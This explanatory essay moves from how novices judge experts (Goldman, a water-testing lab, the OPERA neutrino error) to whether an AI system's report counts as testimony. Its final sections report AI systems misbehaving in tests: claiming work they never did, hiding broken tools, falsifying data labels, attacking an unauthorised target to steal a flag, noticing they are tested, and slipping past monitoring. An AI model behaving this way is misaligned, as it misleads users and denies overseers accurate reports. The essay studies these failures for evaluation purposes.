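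An expert can fail this test without being devoted to anyone. Suppose the microbiologist accepts 80% of the laboratory's positive reports, whether or not they are correct. Her agreement then leaves the manager's probability that the report is correct at 0.55. If she reads the laboratory's records and sometimes notices a missing blank, she might accept 80% of the correct reports but only 40% of the false ones. Her agreement would then double the odds and raise the probability to 0.71, which is enough for a shutdown. The manager should therefore find out whether the microbiologist read the records or only knows the laboratory by reputation.

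Experts may also disagree. Suppose the microbiologist blames a contaminated kit and the laboratory's director says she is wrong. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that someone without expertise in the subject could use to choose between them.

The first is the experts' own arguments. A novice can seldom judge these directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, which means only specialists can tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, she can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

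A novice choosing between two experts can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman denies that the larger group must be right, because a smaller group may be more reliable and its members more independent of one another. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists. A third kind of evidence is what other specialists think of the two experts, including the degrees and accreditations those specialists have awarded them.

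The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, so the difference doesn't prove that their researchers distorted anything. But it is large enough to be a good reason to find out who paid for a study.

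Goldman thinks the fifth kind of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the best. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement that only specialists can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. People can likewise see that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding engines. Once a novice has identified a few experts in this way, she has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

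One objection is that a novice cannot assess most of this evidence. She needs to know the subject to tell whether a reply answers an objection, and the profession to tell whether its members think independently or whether its certificates are evidence of expertise. If a whole field shares a bias, comparing its members will not reveal it. Goldman concedes much of this. He admits, for example, that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's record, and he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

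The objection is strong in the reservoir case. The manager will rarely learn whether a shutdown prevented an outbreak, so the laboratory gains no track record that she can use. But the microbiologist has named a particular error, and the manager can ask the director for the record of a blank that would have detected it. She needs much less expertise to see that he cannot produce one than to decide which expert is better overall.

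### Inspecting a random sample of the work

The record of one blank shows only that the laboratory ran a blank for that batch. To learn whether it usually runs blanks, someone can inspect the records of randomly chosen past batches. The manager can justify a shutdown on the laboratory's positive report only if the laboratory runs blanks at least 74% of the time. If it ran them less often, the chance that ten random batches would all have one would be below 5% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049), so ten batches are enough for a useful check.

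The inspector must choose the batches, and the laboratory must not know in advance which ones, or it could prepare ten good files. If the laboratory cannot predict which batches the inspector will check, it also has a reason to run the blank every time. Suppose skipping a blank saves £20 and the inspector checks one batch in fifty. A fine of more than £1,000 for each missing blank the inspector finds would then make skipping lose money on average, even though the inspector never sees 98% of the batches.

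A dishonest laboratory could report blanks it never ran. The manager could test for this by sending it ten bottles of clean water labelled as reservoir samples. On the figures used here, a laboratory that runs blanks would report all ten correctly 74% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 3% of the time. She would have to send the bottles over several months, because a laboratory that doesn't run blanks could get all ten right if its current kits happened to be clean.

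### Repeating the measurement

The most expensive option is to repeat the work. If a second laboratory uses a different brand of kit and definitely runs a blank, a positive result would raise the manager's belief from 0.55 to 0.97, and a negative result would lower it to 0.20. Either result would settle whether to keep the water off, though she has to decide what to do while she waits. If she only asks the first laboratory to test the water again, it could act in good faith and still use the same contaminated kit and get the same wrong answer.

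The OPERA physicists faced this problem in 2011, when they measured neutrinos that had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos went through about 730 kilometres of rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the uncertainty from equipment and methods was 7.4.

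Few reports describe their checks so fully. The team had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. The Swiss metrology institute had calibrated the satellite receivers that linked the clocks at the two sites, and its German counterpart had tested the link independently. To avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer, the physicists first used outdated settings that gave a meaningless 1,048.5 nanoseconds, and corrected them only after calibrating the equipment. They compared results from day and night, and from summer and other seasons. They listed twelve sources of error with the size of each.

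The team knew of no error that could explain the early arrival, and it offered no theory. A CERN spokesman invited other physicists to scrutinise the work and, ideally, to repeat the measurement elsewhere. In October and November, CERN sent OPERA much shorter pulses so that the team could match each neutrino to the pulse that had produced it. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. This result largely ruled out a mistake in the original statistical matching, but the new test used the same timing system at Gran Sasso.

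In February 2012 the team announced two faults in that system. An optical cable that carried the time signal to the detector's master clock was not fully screwed in. This delayed the signal and made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds earlier than they did. A clock on an electronic board was also running fast, which offset part of this error. In March, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had travelled, on average, at the speed of light. OPERA's corrected result, published in July, differed from light's travel time by 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 15, which is consistent with the speed of light.

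In the original paper, Adam and colleagues gave the delay along the 8.3-kilometre link with the loose cable as 40,996 nanoseconds, accurate to within 1 nanosecond, and added that a portable atomic clock had given the same result. A later version of the paper lists 41,068.6 nanoseconds. The physicists wrote that they had measured one of the delays at CERN three times in two years, but they did not say when they had measured the one at Gran Sasso. Their figure may have been right on the day they measured it, but they also needed to check that the delay stayed the same while they collected their data, and they did not say whether they had.

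If someone had asked whether the team had measured the delay along the fibre, the team could truthfully have said yes. A list of checks shows what a source looked at and how large it believes each error to be, and this team believed an error was at most 1 nanosecond when it was actually 73.

The list was still useful. If all twelve errors had been as large as the team estimated and had acted in the same direction, they would have added up to only about 21 nanoseconds. A reader could work out that either the neutrinos were early, or the team had missed an error or badly underestimated one. The paper also broke the timing system into separate links, each with its own delay, so physicists could test them one at a time. When the team found the fault, it could correct one figure and recalculate the result. If the paper had given only the final speed, outsiders would have had as much reason to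 doubt it but far less idea where to look for a mistake.

Some of the evidence that exposed the fault came from LVD, another detector at Gran Sasso, which had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA since 2007. When physicists compared the two sets of times, they found that OPERA's had shifted between 2008 and 2011 by an amount that matched the anomaly. This comparison did not depend on anyone's memory of how they had connected the cable.

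### Why not demand every check

Refusing to believe any result until one has seen all the checks would defeat the purpose of testimony. People rely on laboratories because they lack the time, equipment and training to do the work themselves. If the manager had to examine and judge every record, she would need most of a microbiologist's training, and she would then believe the result mainly because of her own assessment rather than the laboratory's word.

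Her questions might never end, because each answer can be another report with unstated checks behind it. When the technician tells her that the blank was negative, she could ask how he knows the machine would have detected contamination, and then who calibrated the machine. OPERA's physicists answered many such questions in advance, but readers still had to take their word for the figure of 40,996 nanoseconds.

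Random audits avoid most of this work. An inspector who opens ten files out of a thousand does 1% of the work of opening all of them, and every town that uses the laboratory can rely on what she finds. The manager has to trust the inspector, but can choose one who understands PCR and is not paid by the laboratory.

An audit of ten files will probably not reveal a rare omission. If the laboratory skips one blank in a hundred, the inspector has about a 90% chance of missing it. But a laboratory that runs its blanks 99% of the time is easily careful enough for the manager's purpose, and an omission rare enough to escape the audit is usually too rare to affect her decision.

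This reasoning fails if the inspector's sample was unlike the ones she looked at. The laboratory may run blanks on ordinary days but skip them when a town wants an answer by evening, so she should draw extra files from urgent jobs. She must also check at what stage the technicians added each blank, because one added after extraction can't detect contamination from the kits.

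## Whether an AI system's report can be trusted as a person's word is

The water manager can ask a technician what he did with her sample, and his employer can discipline him if he did it badly. Many results now come instead from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write more. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer can believe such an assistant as she would a person, or can only rely on it as she would on a thermometer.

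### The assistant and the duplicated records

Suppose a hospital researcher wants to know whether patients are less likely to return to hospital if a nurse calls them after they go home. Nurses called 200 patients, and 30 of them came back within a month. Another 200 patients got no call, and 42 of them came back. The researcher gives the data file to an AI assistant, which replies, "I ran the analysis and the effect holds." It does not mention whether it checked for duplicate records.

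With 400 patients, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. But if the hospital's software exported every patient twice, the file would seem to describe 800 patients, and the same calculation would give about 3%. The assistant could do the arithmetic correctly and still report an effect that the data do not support. Counting how many patient numbers occur more than once would reveal the duplication.

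If a statistician had sent the same sentence, the researcher would probably assume that he had looked for duplicates, or had at least noticed 800 patients in a study of 400. She would certainly assume that he had run an analysis, but with the assistant she needs evidence even for that. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, holds that a model's statements about itself are evidence for what they report only if they meet conditions of reference and causation. Here, "I" would have to refer to something that ran the analysis, and the analysis would have to have helped cause the sentence. Šekrst is writing about models' claims about whether they are conscious, and traces their first-person language to example dialogues used in training. An assistant might likewise write "I ran the analysis" because replies to such requests usually begin that way.

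### The case for calling it testimony

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe Christopher Green's argument that machine testimony really is testimony. Green says that two beliefs have the same kind of basis if they have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to her. The researcher reads the assistant's sentence the same way she would read the statistician's, so Green would treat both beliefs alike. But his test requires the beliefs to have equal epistemic status, and she still needs to find out whether they are equally well supported.

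Billy Wheeler argues that if Stella, the creationist teacher in Lackey's example, can testify to evolution without believing in it, a machine's lack of beliefs should not disqualify it from testifying. One could object that Stella at least intends to inform her pupils. Wheeler replies that people also learn from overhearing speakers who did not intend to inform them. But those speakers did intend to inform somebody, which makes the reply weaker than it looks.

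Nickel (2013) argues in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that to be the author of a message, a machine must generate the content through its own processing, deliver it, and usually be sensitive to relevance, evidence and truth. A thermometer does not meet this standard because its designer can predict the reading from the temperature. A route planner does much better because it can produce directions, such as from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, that perhaps no human has ever considered.

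Nickel also requires that the message could be insincere. A machine without intentions can meet this requirement through its design. He imagines a coffee retailer paying engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops, which would make the directions insincere.

A machine can meet all these conditions without being able to answer for what it produces. Nickel's solution is proxy speech, in which the machine supplies the words and a person or company takes responsibility for them. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She chooses the bag, but he answers for the purchase. On this view, the researcher is entitled to expect a check for duplicates if whoever deployed the assistant has promised that its analyses will meet normal standards. Nickel warns that companies may try to avoid this responsibility. An airline's ticket seller, for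 example, might disown sales made on a day when its system had missed a price rise. If the researcher set up the assistant herself, she may be the one responsible for it.

Freiman and Miller prefer the term "quasi-testimony". They think Nickel's insincerity condition excludes too much, because an airport announcement is still an assertion when a computer makes it instead of an employee. On their definition, a machine's output is quasi-testimony if the machine was designed to produce something that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the output conforms to a norm like the one that governs testimony in the same setting. If statisticians must look for duplicates before they announce an effect, the researcher may expect the same of quasi-testimony about an effect. However, she can see only that the sentence resembles a statistician's. To know whether it conforms to the norm, she would already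 have to know something about the check that the report doesn't mention.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction that Miranda Fricker developed from Craig's work, between an informant and a mere source of information. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they challenge an informant, accept her corrections and grow frustrated when she is evasive. The paper calls AI systems' outputs functional testimony because people treat the systems as informants. But people can do this by mistake. Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she thought someone at the company's headquarters was handling them.

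### Words that nobody stands behind

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on responsibility for defending it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, so the child has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot make claims either, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything. In their view, a machine's output justifies a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for that output.

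On this view, the researcher may assume nothing about duplicates until someone takes responsibility for the result and any errors in it. This is a sensible rule for a hospital, but it seems too strict as an account of evidence. Tree rings give a forester a reason to believe that an oak is two hundred years old, although no one is responsible for what the rings show. An assistant's results are also evidence if the researcher knows that they are usually correct.

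Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, give a different argument against the testimony view. They hold that a person who asserts something has judged it true, using evidence about the world and her own beliefs and preferences. ChatGPT, in their view, has no such evidence, beliefs or preferences and can only mimic the judgement. This is more convincing for a model that answers from its training alone than for an assistant that runs a program on the hospital's file. Whether or not anything in the assistant counts as a judgement, the program's output depends on the patients' records, and the researcher mainly needs that connection to the world.

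### The assistant as an instrument

Goldberg counts a speaker's thinking when assessing how reliable the hearer's belief is, as Gerken explains in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) defends not treating a mere mechanism, such as a clock, the same way. In a later paper that Freiman and Miller quote, he says that relying on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds, such as its observed track record or her reasons for trusting its manufacturer.

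Whether an assistant's report can be trusted as a person's word is matters a great deal when the report leaves out a check. If a statistician looked for duplicates, his work improves the researcher's justification for trusting the result, even if she never hears about it. If the assistant is an instrument, the same check makes its result more reliable but does not improve her justification. She may assume only what her own evidence supports, perhaps that the assistant has handled similar files correctly before.

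Goldberg also divides responsibility differently for instruments and people. When a father takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for its general reliability but not for the reading of 38.2°C, whereas a woman who tells him that the clinic is open vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller reply that some people vouch for no particular content either. In their example, a constable asks after his wife, and the answer reaches him through a neighbour, a woman hanging out laundry and a paperboy, each responsible only for passing it on accurately. Human testimony can work this way, but a statistician who reports his own analysis is not just passing on what someone else said.

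*Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg 2017) gives the makers a larger role. Users are entitled to expect certain things of the people who design and manufacture an instrument. If the instrument misleads a user because its makers did not meet those expectations, her belief may not be justified, even though she did nothing wrong. So whether the researcher's belief is justified depends partly on whether she was entitled to expect the developer to have made the assistant look for duplicates. She is more entitled to expect this of a product sold for analysing hospital data than of a general-purpose assistant.

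The comparison with thermometers is weakest on calibration. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its makers can test it over its whole range. Even atomic clocks run at slightly different rates, so people have to keep comparing and adjusting them. An assistant may get a payroll file one day and patient records the next, and good performance on one is limited evidence about the other.

### A category of its own

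Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects comparing an AI system's report to either human testimony or an instrument's reading. He thinks accounts of testimony assume a human speaker with intentions and responsibilities, while accounts of instruments focus on whether a signal is reliable and neglect what a sentence means. He proposes the category of "technology-based beliefs", whose source is not human but whose content arrives in ordinary language. Freiman (2024) calls the outputs "AI-testimony" if they express propositions, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering them, and they seem to the hearer like a human's.

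He also considers whether an assistant gives the collective testimony of everyone whose writing it was trained on. He rejects this because those people did not intend to testify, and because it would obscure the responsibility of the engineers and companies who built the system. The duplicated records give another reason to reject it. Many statisticians have advised checking for duplicates, but none of them has seen this hospital's file, so they cannot testify about what it contains.

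Freiman's category sensibly lets the researcher examine both the software and the sentence, but it does not tell her what to assume about a check that the report doesn't mention. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the more definite claim that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony without acquiring the standing of a testifier. Measurement, review and correction may begin when a person or institution uses its output. The hospital would then have to arrange the check for duplicates itself.

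These positions offer competing definitions, but a hearer can combine parts of them. Nickel gives the best account of who should answer for an error, and Goldberg's rule about thermometers is the safest guide to what the researcher may assume. An assistant's sentence can have an author in Nickel's sense without giving the researcher any evidence that the assistant looked for duplicates. To judge whether it did, she has to consider which of her usual reasons for trusting a statistician still apply.

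### Training and sanctions

A trained statistician has probably met duplicated records before, and his colleagues would expect him to look for them. The researcher can therefore explain the statistician's silence the same way as the laboratory's silence about its blank. An assistant has learned about such habits from people's written descriptions, but published reports often omit them, as the Swiss papers on animal experiments did. A system that learned research methods only from papers would seldom see some of the most ordinary checks. Textbooks and published code presumably fill part of this gap.

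Developers can also replace professional training with tests. They could give an assistant thousands of files with planted duplicates and keep training it until it found nearly all of them, which no university does with its students. Goldberg suggests that anyone familiar with an established practice can infer that its members probably follow its norms, and so can trust an instrument without inspecting it. But the researcher needs to know that the developer's practice includes testing for missed duplicates. A statistician's training may help him recognise a problem his teachers never mentioned, whereas a test directly shows only how the assistant handles the problems it contains.

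Sanctions are another reason to trust people. Sparrow and Flenady observe that someone who makes a bad claim may feel shame, be excluded from later discussions, or be formally punished for malpractice. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, says that people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it. An AI assistant has nothing comparable to lose. This matters less if testing makes it careful by other means, since people also trust thermometers, which can't be sanctioned. Its developer can lose customers, though one missed duplicate in one hospital is unlikely to drive many away.

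The person who adopts the output can still face sanctions. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a case in which Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, drafted an expert declaration about deepfakes with help from a language model. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist, and the court excluded his testimony. It reminded the lawyers who filed the declaration that they had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for its accuracy, and suggested that lawyers may need to ask experts how they verified any AI material. The ruling gives other experts a good reason to check, but Hancock already had a reputation to protect and his declaration still contained false citations.

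### Careful prose and strange mistakes

People often take a careful report as a sign of careful work. Suppose careful statisticians write a careful report nine times out of ten, and careless ones only three times out of ten. A careful report then triples the odds that the work was careful. An AI assistant may write equally polished prose whether or not it checked for duplicates. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the polish would be no evidence that it checked.

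An AI assistant can supply far more detail than a busy statistician would, with almost no extra work. For example, the researcher can ask how many rows the file had before and after the assistant removed duplicates. But a language model can write a plausible number without counting anything, so a log that the analysis software produced automatically is better evidence than the assistant's summary.

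People also know roughly what mistakes other people make, which helps them decide what to ask. Freiman and Miller argue that machines err differently. They cite a driver whose card was charged 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, which any cashier would have noticed. Similarly, a statistician who knew the hospital might wonder where 800 patients had come from, while a program would process the file without flagging the number. If the researcher asks only about the mistakes a statistician might make, she may miss the one the assistant made.

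But Freiman and Miller say that the differences they list depend on the technology of their time, and some have already faded. They wrote in 2020 that machines cannot joke or easily change the subject, but current assistants routinely do both. An assistant may now also notice that 800 is a strange number of patients. Unfamiliar errors can even be an advantage, because a statistician and an assistant can check each other better if they tend to make different mistakes. Two assistants built on the same model are more likely to share errors, like two laboratories using kits from the same batch.

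### Very long track records

An AI system can build up a longer track record than any human expert. Freiman describes Ernest Sosa's view that each successful use of an instrument gives the user more support for relying on it. An assistant with many users may complete more analyses in a week than a statistician does in a career.

However, if only one file in a hundred contains duplicates that would change the result, most of these analyses provide little evidence about the missing check. Freiman objects that Sosa does not explain how users learn that an instrument is reliable. This is a serious problem here, because a researcher who never discovers the duplicates will count a false result as a success.

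A long record is more useful if someone has identified the difficult cases. About 100 of 10,000 files would contain such duplicates. If the assistant found them in all 100, it probably misses fewer than 3%, since an assistant that missed 3% would have a perfect record less than 5% of the time. A statistician who found the duplicates in all of the only ten such files he has seen might still miss a quarter of them in general, since someone with that miss rate would have a perfect record on ten files about 6% of the time. So the assistant's record can be much better evidence than the statistician's, provided that the developer has not changed the system since and the researcher's file resembles those in the record.

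### When it matters who or what the source is

The researcher may be able to avoid most of these questions by looking at the file. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, distinguishes verification, in which someone can inspect the support for a claim, from testimony, in which she cannot. He discusses how AI systems should weigh their sources, but people can apply the same distinction to AI systems. It matters who made a claim and what they had to gain or lose when the claim rests on testimony, but the source's identity should not affect how strong the support is when someone can inspect it.

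If the assistant provides its code and the researcher has the data, she can count the patient numbers herself. She will find 400 different numbers in 800 rows, whether a statistician, an assistant or a student wrote the code. If the file belongs to another hospital that cannot share it, she has to rely on the source for that count, and she must again ask about the source's training, sanctions and track record.

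Most reports contain claims of both kinds. The researcher can check the final calculation from the code, but she needs a complete log of the session to see whether the assistant tried nine other analyses first and reported the only one that gave an effect. She may not be able to tell from the file that one patient registered twice under different numbers, or that a clerk entered the wrong discharge date. She depends on the hospital's staff for those facts, whoever did the analysis.

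She also has to understand what she inspects. If she cannot read code, having access to it does not let her verify the assistant's claim. She can ask a colleague to read it for her, but then she is relying on his testimony and needs to know whether he looked for duplicates.

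## What tests show about AI systems' reports of their own work

The hospital researcher cannot tell from the sentence "I ran the analysis and the effect holds" whether the assistant looked for duplicates, or even whether it ran anything. Knowing how often such systems report work they have not done would help her. Testers can measure this by setting a task where they already know what the system did, or could not have done, and comparing that with its final message. Most of the recent figures come from the companies that sell the systems.

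### A search tool that does not work

Companies often publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple test of honesty. OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to acknowledge this in its final message. With the largest reasoning budget, GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 77.8% of the time.

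These figures affect what a user can infer when a model mentions no problem. Suppose the search tool fails in one request out of twenty, and the model never reports a failure that did not happen. If Sol mentions no problem, the probability that the tool failed drops only from 5% to 3.9%. If Astra mentions none, it drops to about 0.08%.

However, a missing tool is hard to overlook because it produces an error. No error message appears when an assistant forgets to check for duplicate records, so Astra could report nearly every broken tool and still leave out checks it had not considered. A test of dots, agents built on Astra that work for long periods on their own, comes closer to this problem. OpenAI gave them 151 tasks with notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, to see whether they would check the underlying evidence and stay within their instructions,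 and observed no failures. If the true failure rate were 2%, 151 successes in a row would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so the rate on tasks like these is probably below 2%.

When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that Sol's failure rate on the search test was ten times as high as Astra's. After a slight update to the test, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, which makes Sol's rate almost fifty times as high. With simulated time limits between four minutes and a year, Astra failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time, which would make Sol's rate roughly 24 to 31 times as high. When one rate is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot, so the percentages are more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a reply.

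### False reports during coding work

Another OpenAI test, closer to the researcher's problem, counts misleading statements in a model's final response to a coding task, including false reports that the model completed an action, verified something or is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user will get a false report.

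To estimate what happens in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each generate a new one, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then checked the new turns for misbehaviour and rated its severity. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of fault, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples. More serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Several of the serious cases OpenAI describes involve actions the user had not approved, such as using a secret access key, rather than false reports.

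The comparison has a weakness that the search test avoids. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by examining the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, but also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be a decline in detection. The two models would be equally prone to minor faults if monitoring detected Astra's only 70% as often as Sol's, and equally prone to serious faults if it detected Astra's only 47% as often. Nobody has shown that monitoring misses this many, and most of the evidence that Astra can evade it comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. In the search test, OpenAI knows that the tool is broken and needs to read only the final message.

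Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing that it had.

### What outside testers examined

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or failed to correct it. So a researcher who asks an assistant whether its data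 are genuine may get the same false claim again.

Apollo warned against drawing much comfort from the low rates. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The low rates may therefore not reflect how Astra behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

The table separates OpenAI's own measurements from Apollo's, though OpenAI published both.

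| What the test counted | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failure to mention a broken search tool | OpenAI | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Tasks with a flag for minor misbehaviour | OpenAI | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with a flag for serious misbehaviour | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Runs with falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

A developer's report on its own tests can also contain mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. Readers of the original card could not tell this from the scores.

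Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model the same day. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks and impossible ones to its testing. Impossible tasks help test honesty because the model must either admit failure or pretend to succeed. But an overall audit score combines many kinds of behaviour, so a user cannot tell from it how often the model claims to have made a check that it did not make.

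The announcement also names METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, among the outsiders who tested the model before release. METR (2026) studied whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. In its summary, METR does not attempt to assess the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, so METR's involvement does not confirm the good results on honesty. METR worked without payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it.

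### Earlier models that described imaginary work

Anthropic reportedly examined 886 sessions of everyday work with a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model from June 2026. The most common failure, stating an unverified guess as fact, occurred 41 times. Anthropic used Claude itself to screen the sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, so the count probably leaves out many small exaggerations and any that Claude failed to recognise.

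*Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, lists some cases Anthropic disclosed in which the model misreported its own work. In one, Claude said it was looking after some pull requests (proposed changes to a program) when it was not. In another, it made up a check of which model had produced a transcript. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate how Opus 4.8 falls short of a human researcher, so they do not show how common such failures are.

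*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's openness about the limits of its tests but argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that other findings in the card call into question. It does not claim that the model is unsafe. The same objection applies when OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring to compare a model with one whose chain of thought reveals less.

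In April 2025, the independent research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reported its tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code, in some cases on its own laptop. When one user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number and described the software test that the number had supposedly passed. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

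Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was that training had rewarded correct answers without checking whether the model described its methods truthfully. Another was that OpenAI's system removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new question. When a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, o3 no longer had access to that reasoning, and it produced a plausible account instead of reporting this. Such an account can be false even if the answer is right.

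### Research that runs but does not answer the question

An assistant can do all the work it describes and still produce a poor result. In two case studies published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

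The original researchers were well placed to notice a badly chosen comparison or a conclusion that went beyond the data, but they might also have been too hard on an approach that differed from their own. There were also only two cases, and if half of all such results were good enough, the researchers would still reject both about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, although Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that this model too remains far from substituting for the company's own scientists and engineers.

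The study distinguishes between doing the engineering and answering the question, which people often judge together. Working code is good evidence of the first but much weaker evidence of the second. In the hospital example, the assistant might remove every duplicate record and write a flawless program. But if the nurses had chosen to call the patients who seemed most likely to recover, the comparison would still provide little evidence of whether the calls helped. The researcher would have to find out how the nurses chose their patients, and she couldn't learn that from any log of the analysis.

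### Scores that depend on how testers count cheating

Many tests of AI systems use an automatic scorer, which checks whether the system produced the required result. A system can sometimes produce that result by cheating, and then the score depends on how the testers treat those runs.

OpenAI built a test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a particular program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI hid a second flag in nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to steal the second flag in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. It solved the assigned problem honestly in 0.3%.

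A scorer that accepted either flag would have given Sol about 53%. Sol's score would be 0.3% if OpenAI counted every attempt to cheat as a failure, and about 0.7% if it excluded the runs with those attempts. The gap between 53% and these lower scores would normally be much smaller, because OpenAI chose these problems for their difficulty and ran the test without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried to get the second flag, and it solved 1.3% of the problems without cheating.

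In June 2026, METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to finish the task properly. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions but can skew the sample, since models may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest.

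A reader who learns only that a model passed 53% of a test cannot tell which scoring rule the testers used. She needs the number of honest successes, the number of attempts to cheat and the rule for combining them. She must also trust that the testers could recognise cheating. OpenAI knew where it had planted the second flag, but testers will not always know in advance how a model might cheat.

### Training a model to confess

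One approach is to ask the model what it left undone. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to train a model to answer that question. After the model gives its normal answer, it is asked for a separate report, which the researchers call a confession. In it, the model has to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, including implied ones, assess whether it followed each one, and describe anything it was unsure about.

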